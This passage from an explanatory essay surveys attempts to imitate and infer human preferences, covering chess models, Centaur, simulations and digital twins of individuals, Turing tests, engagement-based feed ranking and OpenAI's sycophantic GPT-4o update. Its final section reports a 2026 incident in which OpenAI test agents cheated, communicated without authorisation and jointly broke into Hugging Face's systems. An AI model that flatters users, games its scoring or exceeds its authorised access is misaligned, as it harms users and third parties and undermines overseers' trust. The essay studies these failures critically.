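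Stockfish, a leading conventional program, matched 33–41% of the human moves, and Leela, an open version of AlphaZero, matched at most 46%. Maia matched between 46% and 53%, and each version did best on players close to the level it had trained on. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish could search made it weaker but not more human, and its stronger versions predicted human moves better at almost every skill level. This is evidence against treating a weak player as a strong one who looks fewer moves ahead, one of the simple models of human error that researchers have used to infer goals.

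Any two of the Maia versions that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared chose the same move 65–79% of the time, more often than they matched the moves people played. Each version always picks the move to which it gives the highest probability, while real players often choose another. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises accuracy as a measure because it doesn't capture the natural variability of human decisions.

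*Chessformer* (2026) introduces Maia-3, a successor to the original Maia that takes the players' ratings into account and learned from games played up to July 2025. *Amadeus* (2026) reports Maia-3's accuracy as 57.1%. This is about four percentage points higher than the original's, but the comparison is rough because the test positions differ from those used in 2020.

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, fitted Maia to individuals by training it further on the games of 400 players, separately for each player. For players with 40,000 games, accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. For those with 5,000 games, which would take a typical person about 1,000 hours to play, it rose from 53% to 55%. For those with only 1,000 games it fell to 50%, probably because the model had learned chance patterns in a small sample. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025),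 in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the amount of data needed. They first trained a model on players with long records, then started each new player from the most similar of these. Twenty games were then enough to raise accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2%.

Identifying a player is much easier than imitating one, so the results for identification look much stronger than these gains. Given 100 games by one of the 400 players, McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified the player 98% of the time by checking whose model predicted the moves best. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) reports 94.4% with 47,864 players. If the right model predicts 55% of moves and a wrong one predicts 50%, then over 3,000 moves the right model makes 1,650 correct predictions and the wrong one about 1,500. That difference is enough to tell them apart reliably, but the right model still gets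 1,350 moves wrong.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues could identify players equally well from their blunders alone. Mistakes are apparently as distinctive as good moves, so a single general model of human error would leave out a lot about each player.

### Centaur

In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to build one model of human behaviour across many psychological tasks. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments. According to Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. He reports that the resulting model, Centaur, predicted people's choices better than the best existing models, each designed by specialists for one task.

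Centaur makes these predictions after reading what the same participant has done so far, which helps it more than one might expect. If someone in a gambling task repeats their previous choice nine times out of ten, a program that always predicts a repeat is right 90% of the time, but if it played the game alone, it would make the same choice every time. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur both ways on three tasks. Centaur predicted people's next choices well, but when it had to act on its own, its behaviour differed systematically from theirs. An imitator that acts for someone also has to act on its own, and its errors can compound.

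Other critics question what Centaur shows about the mind. Pirolli calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that before publication its developers toned down their claim to have a unified model of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also disputes that similar behaviour implies similar mechanisms. If the aim is only to copy human behaviour, the mechanism matters mainly in new situations.

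Centaur did better in a less demanding role in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), which used it to simulate 25 participants for each of a series of experiments. AI agents then used the simulated data to develop theories of how people choose. The experimenters tested these theories on ten experiments with real people and found that theories from simulated data can generalise to humans. Such a theory can succeed if the simulated participants get general tendencies right, even if none of them resembles a particular person.

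### Interviews with a thousand people

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to copy particular people. An AI interviewer interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and their views on society. The participants then took a personality test, played games for real money, took part in five psychology experiments and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a person, the researchers gave a language model, GPT-4o, the full transcript of that person's interview and told it to answer as that person would.

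The simulations matched 69% of people's answers to 177 survey questions. People repeated 81% of their own answers when asked again, so the normalised accuracy was 0.85. Random answers would have matched 27%. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, about 14 points lower than those given the interview.

The five experiments compared groups, for instance to test whether having power makes people less trusting. Four of the effects appeared among the real participants, and the same four appeared in the simulations. The real and simulated effect sizes had a correlation of 0.98, but correlation does not depend on scale. The effect of power on trust was 0.33 standard deviations among the real people and 2.97 among the simulated ones, nine times as large. A researcher could have used the simulations to predict how the effects ranked by size, but not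 how large they would be.

### Digital twins

A language model that simulates a particular person is often called a digital twin. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues tested twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and much else. These twins had achieved a normalised accuracy of 0.88 in an earlier test on questions from the same dataset. The new test consisted of 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share an article or apply for a job. The researchers invited the original participants to take part, then put the same questions to their twins.

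This time they measured accuracy as one minus the average error, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome, to see whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
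|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the model's ordinary answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of personal answers therefore hardly improved accuracy over 14 demographic facts. They improved the correlation more, and Peng and colleagues explain how this is possible. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. From demographics alone, the model might answer 3 for both. With the full data, it might answer 3 and 5. This puts the two people in the right order, but each answer is still one point off.

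Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated them differently. They compared each person's answers with their simulation's across many questions, rather than comparing answers to one question across many people. Some things get high ratings from nearly everyone and others get low ones, so a model that gave everybody the average answers could correlate well with each person without distinguishing between them.

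The twins' answers also varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to the answers the model gave without any information about the person than to the person's own answers. Twins of educated, well-paid and politically moderate people were more accurate than others. Most of these results came from GPT-4.1, but newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better, and twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT.

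People tend to stay with whatever option someone has already selected for them, and psychologists have published many studies of this default effect. The twins showed it strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a new one that Peng and colleagues had designed. A model can reproduce a famous result because its training data describes that result, so success on classic experiments is weak evidence that the model would act like a person in an unfamiliar situation.

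### Progress in 2026

A 2026 revision of the interview study, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions. They also tried combining the interview with the person's other survey answers.

The model distinguished between individuals much better when it had both their interview and survey data. With only demographic facts, its answers matched the person's 61% of the time and matched the answers it gave with no information about the person 75% of the time. With the interview and survey data, it matched the person's answers 73% of the time and its no-information answers 64% of the time. People matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time, so the model's normalised accuracy (73% divided by 80%) was about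 0.91. The spread of the simulated answers rose from 0.70 to 0.87 of the spread of the real answers.

This weakens the conclusion that language models can't get beyond stereotypes, at least for survey questions about attitudes. Some of the success came from looking up answers, since the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten. They gave a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. The simulated effects in the five experiments were typically about five times too large. Three of the researchers have founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, but only after they had designed the study and collected the data.

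Copying the average answers of groups remains much easier, partly because groups are often alike. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) predicted how different groups would answer survey questions. Using the national result as the prediction for every group gave an average total variation distance of 0.056, meaning that only 5.6% of answers would have had to change to match the real ones. A statistical model based on demographics reduced this to 0.051, and the language model built for the study reduced it to 0.045. A low distance therefore has to be judged against simple baselines like these.

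In the same experiment, on opinion surveys of the kind used in its training, the specialised model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which had seen only a few examples. On new questions it did worse, with a distance of 0.047, compared with 0.037 and 0.033 for the two general models. Training on records of human answers helped a small model that can run on a laptop match much more powerful ones, but only on the kind of question it was trained on.

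### Answers and conduct

The money games in the interview study show how people act when their choices cost them money. In one game, a person decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the simulations' average error.

Claude's error was 0.27 with demographic facts alone, 0.28 with the interview, and 0.29 with both the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28, while people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The two-hour interview and long survey had made the simulations better at predicting what people said, but no better at predicting what they did with money. The correlation with people's choices fell from 0.56 with demographic facts to between 0.45 and 0.50 with the richer data.

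On average, the simulated choices were also closer than people's to the choice that would earn the most. Peng and colleagues found something similar in their twins, whose answers tended to be too well informed and too rational. This excess rationality is hard to reduce. Training another language model on participants' own responses made it too generous instead. It had the lowest error in the games, 0.24, but did so by giving the same answer for nearly everyone.

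Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves but not how they respond to incentives. They propose adding records of what people do, such as their everyday computer use. This seems sensible, but it again relies on learning from behaviour, which requires enough examples of each kind of situation the copy will face.

The games also tested behaviour only when little was at stake. Participants could earn a bonus of at most $10, and their choices didn't affect their jobs or friendships. If simulations can't predict a person's choices here better than the average choice does, there is little reason to trust them with larger decisions, though people might behave more predictably when more depends on it.

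### Passing for human

Alan Turing proposed a test in 1950 in which a machine and a person answer a questioner in writing, and the machine tries to convince the questioner that it is the human. Language models came close to passing simplified versions of this test before 2025. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. The players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when it was a model.

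Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, returned to Turing's three-party design. In 1,023 games, a questioner exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. Questioners chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and in 36% without these instructions. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23% of its games, so they could usually recognise a poor imitation.

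A perfect copy of the human players would have won half of its games. The machine won 73%, which means that questioners could detect a difference between it and the people but misread it. Most of them made small talk or asked about opinions and feelings, and they judged mainly by the style of the messages. They did better when they wrote something strange or tried to override the machine's instructions, but few did this.

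The result depends on how the machine and the person communicate. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model passed a three-party test in written Finnish, though only 66 people had registered for the study. *Human or Machine?* (2026), however, found that human judges of spoken conversations were right 73% of the time. All of these tests were short, and a model can pass them and still be poor at imitating individuals. GPT-4.5 had to seem like a person, but not a particular one, so it could make up whatever life suited the conversation. A model posing as the dieter would have to describe the dieter's own life, and the dieter's friends might still recognise it as an imitation.

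### Acting for a person

None of these experiments follows an imitator that acts for someone over months with real stakes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls the interview study the best evidence so far that a model can copy a particular person, but notes that it covers recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. The study doesn't test long-term behaviour or whether people who know the person well would accept the copy. In most of the studies, the experimenters set each question, so a wrong answer doesn't affect what the copy faces next.

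*Amadeus* uses a somewhat more realistic test. It fits a model to each of several chess players, withholding every game they have played against one another. It then has the models play each other and compares the results with the withheld games. Each model has to respond to another model's moves, in positions that its own earlier moves helped create. But a chess game lasts minutes, the rules never change, and losing does the player very little harm.

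The experiments are also far too small to test the main safety argument for imitation, that a good copy of a decent person would almost never do something the person would never do. The interview study includes five money games for each of 1,052 people, or 5,260 choices for each version of the simulation. Even if every game had offered a chance to do something disastrous and no simulation had taken it, the result would show with 95% confidence only that simulations do so less than about once in 1,750 choices. That limit is still far too high for an assistant that makes 100 such choices a day.

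## What deployed systems show

Systems in everyday use make decisions with real consequences for people, and they make so many that even a one-in-a-million fault will turn up. But outsiders seldom have a comparison group that would show what caused a fault. Companies compare versions of a system on similar users but publish few of the results, and often the only detailed account of a failure comes from the company responsible.

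### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies were inferring preferences from behaviour long before chatbots became popular. A ranking program predicts which posts each user will reply to, share or linger over, and shows those first. This applies the idea of revealed preference to engagement instead of purchases, treating engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's program was predicting ten kinds of engagement in April 2023.

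Users choose whom to follow, and some may enjoy angry posts, so an angry feed alone doesn't prove that the ranking program has misjudged what they want. To allow for this, Milli and colleagues audited the feeds of 806 American users in February 2023. They collected the first ten posts the program would have shown each person and the ten most recent posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read all the posts in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see posts like it. This let the researchers compare each person's responses to the two sets of posts.

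| Posts chosen for engagement, compared with the most recent posts | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wanted such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

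By the usual conventions, a difference of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is medium. The program therefore made feeds considerably angrier, while users liked its choices slightly more overall but its political choices slightly less. Yet Twitter's randomised tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, showed that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking. For political posts, what people did conflicted with what they said they liked, much as people's choices between bets can conflict with the prices they name for them.

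Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. They kept the ten posts that each person had rated highest, out of about twenty. These posts were less angry and less partisan than the ones chosen for engagement, almost entirely because the new feed had fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Users could only answer yes, no or indifferent, so many posts tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side, but they also added a value that the users' ratings had not supplied.

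This re-ranking is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because about half of the available posts had already been chosen for engagement. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating posts one at a time is different from scrolling past them. The audit also does not show lasting harm. It cites a study of Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, which found that ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation over periods of up to three months.

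### Why more clicks don't reveal what users want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how engagement could mislead even a platform that cared only about its users' happiness. It compares the platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

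In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side gets an average value of $\bar v$ from each post while it is still interested, and after each post it remains interested with probability $q$. Each post also takes up time worth $W$. The impulsive side reacts faster, and with probability $p$ it moves on to the next post before the reflective side can stop. The expected number of posts in a session, $T$, and the session's expected value to the reflective side, $S$, are

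$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the posts that the reflective side wants to see. The second covers the posts after those, which make the session longer but less valuable. The reflective side decides whether to open the app, and it doesn't open it if it expects the session to have negative value.

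Suppose each post is worth 2 to an interested user and takes time worth 1. The platform tests two changes, one that makes posts interesting for longer and one that makes them harder to stop reading.

| | Posts the user wants | Further posts | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More interesting posts | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Posts that are harder to stop reading | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

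Both changes double the average session, but one doubles its value while the other eliminates it. Collecting more sessions gives a more precise estimate of the total but doesn't show how to divide it between the two sides.

The full distribution of session lengths doesn't settle the matter either, because swapping $p$ and $q$ doesn't change it. A user who, on average, wants 20 posts and then reads one more on impulse has the same distribution of session lengths as one who wants two posts and then reads 19 more, provided the second user finds the first posts good enough to keep coming back. This is a simple case of the problem of splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward. Even though the observer knows what form the planner takes, they can't tell how much of the behaviour reflects what the user wants.

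Experiments on users can also look successful for a long time. If a platform keeps making its posts harder to stop reading and changes nothing else, engagement rises steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement peaks just when a session's value has fallen to zero. If harder-to-stop posts are also better posts, users gain at first. If, in the case above, the average value of a post rises from 2 towards 3 as $p$ rises from 0 towards 1, users do best with sessions of about 12 posts, which are worth about 14.7 to them. A platform that maximised engagement would extend sessions to about 30 posts, making them worth nothing to users. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted attributes, pursuing the proxy helps up to a point and then does harm.

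Other data could help. Milli and colleagues cite a recommender by Agarwal and colleagues that estimates people's more considered preferences from when they return to a platform. This makes sense in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where the reflective side decides when to visit, but it wouldn't work for someone who opens the app out of habit. Both approaches also treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues state this assumption openly, and because it is normative, no record of clicks could confirm it.

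### An assistant trained on approval

Whether people say they liked a chat assistant's answer can be an unreliable guide to what they want, even though it is more direct evidence than how long they stayed. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, because the model had become sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses "sycophantic" to describe a model that pursues human approval single-mindedly, for instance by flattering people instead of giving them better answers.

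According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

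The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

None of OpenAI's tests before the release specifically measured sycophancy, and the results generally looked good. In a trial comparing the new version with the existing one, the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. The company later called this the wrong decision.

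This trial had the comparison group that outsiders usually lack, but OpenAI judged the two versions by users' ratings, preferences and usage, which are close to the signal it had just added to training. Suppose users approve of 70% of flattering answers and 60% of candid ones. A larger trial would measure this gap more precisely, but the flattering version would still score higher. To find out whether the flattery was good for people, OpenAI needed a different measure, such as what users thought of the advice a month later. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

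A liking for agreement skews ratings in a consistent direction, so it doesn't average out over many ratings as the random errors in noisy rationality would. If the dieter asks whether one slice of cake would matter and the assistant answers that they deserve a treat, the dieter may well give the answer a thumbs-up and regret the slice the next morning, but the rating records only the first reaction.

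The episode also bears on the debate about fragility. OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle update, but the new model could encourage people to act rashly. The company noticed the fault within days and was able to restore the old version. This supports Katja Grace's view that the danger of an imperfect AI depends heavily on whether people can still correct it. Correction was easy here partly because the fault was obvious once many people were using the model.

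The only explanation of the cause comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment. Its report includes no figures for how often the model flattered people or how much each change contributed. The thumbs-up signal is a plausible cause, but the company had changed several things at once, and the report includes no test that separates their effects.

### Agents trained to imitate people and then to succeed

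In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not released the main model involved, but the agents entered real systems. Like other language models, the agents had first learned to predict human text and were then trained with reinforcement learning, so the incident is evidence about whether conduct learned from people survives later training.

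Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report, says that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

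METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their work would be scored, though an observer who saw only the break-in might conclude that they were trying to steal answers. According to OpenAI, most of them had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they got it. The program did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. An observer has to know about the false belief to infer the goal correctly, as with the dieter who wrongly thinks a cake contains no sugar.

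The agents' written reasoning made this possible, but there was far too much text for people to read. The investigators therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but couldn't rule it out.

The agents still behaved like people in many ways. They divided up work, thanked one another, apologised for mistakes, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to help the others. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview (*Ajeya Cotra*) that training on human text gave the agents concepts such as sacrifice and the collective, and that reinforcement learning then made them creative in pursuing goals. She also said their drives are in many ways alien.

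Some moral scruples survived too. OpenAI reports that some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, and that others objected to particular tactics. But agents seldom acted on these scruples. Of 533 agents that METR counted as active on the main message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, even though agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval.

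These agents had evidently kept the concepts people use to discuss right and wrong, but most of the agents didn't act on those concepts. Reinforcement learning may be part of the reason. OpenAI found that attempts at complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced these attempts. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. The company says only that the reinforced cheating may have contributed to the incident. Cotra pointed out to Patel that training can't have reinforced the whole plan, since the agents had never attacked Hugging Face during training. She thinks they combined habits that training had rewarded with a general ability to plan.

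This evidence is consistent with the theoretical argument that training an imitator for reward can make it act in ways its demonstrators would have avoided. But it doesn't show that the imitator behaved better before that training. Testing that would require giving the same tasks to the earlier version of the model, which might fail to break in only because it lacked the skill. People also cheat and break into computers, sometimes for the challenge, and write about it, so the agents may have acted this way partly because they were imitating people whose text they had learned from.

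The number of agents makes the evidence look stronger than it is. About 95% of those in the attack ran the same model, and they read and answered one another's messages, so their decisions were not 700 independent observations. The group's behaviour is weak evidence of what each agent would have done alone. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the message board, but many of those may not have found it. Neither number measures how often such agents would misbehave when given the chance.

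OpenAI was also running the agents without many of the safeguards it uses for the public. In a later test, it found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This suggests that their conduct depended heavily on the setting, so the incident is a poor guide to how they would act in other settings.

METR's investigation couldn't establish how the behaviour arose, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked for the analysis and limited the period it covered. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, though METR says it noted every omission that was important to its conclusions. One reader of the online version, *Brief independent investigation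 of agents’ behavior*, objected that OpenAI had taken credit for an independent inquiry while imposing very restrictive terms. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to check whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, a check that could take weeks or months.

A more direct test would be to train copies of one base model with different rewards and then give them all the same impossible tasks. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely. If copies trained this way behaved well and copies rewarded only for success did not, the choice of reward would explain much of the difference. If both behaved badly, the cause would more likely be the human text or something else the copies had in common.
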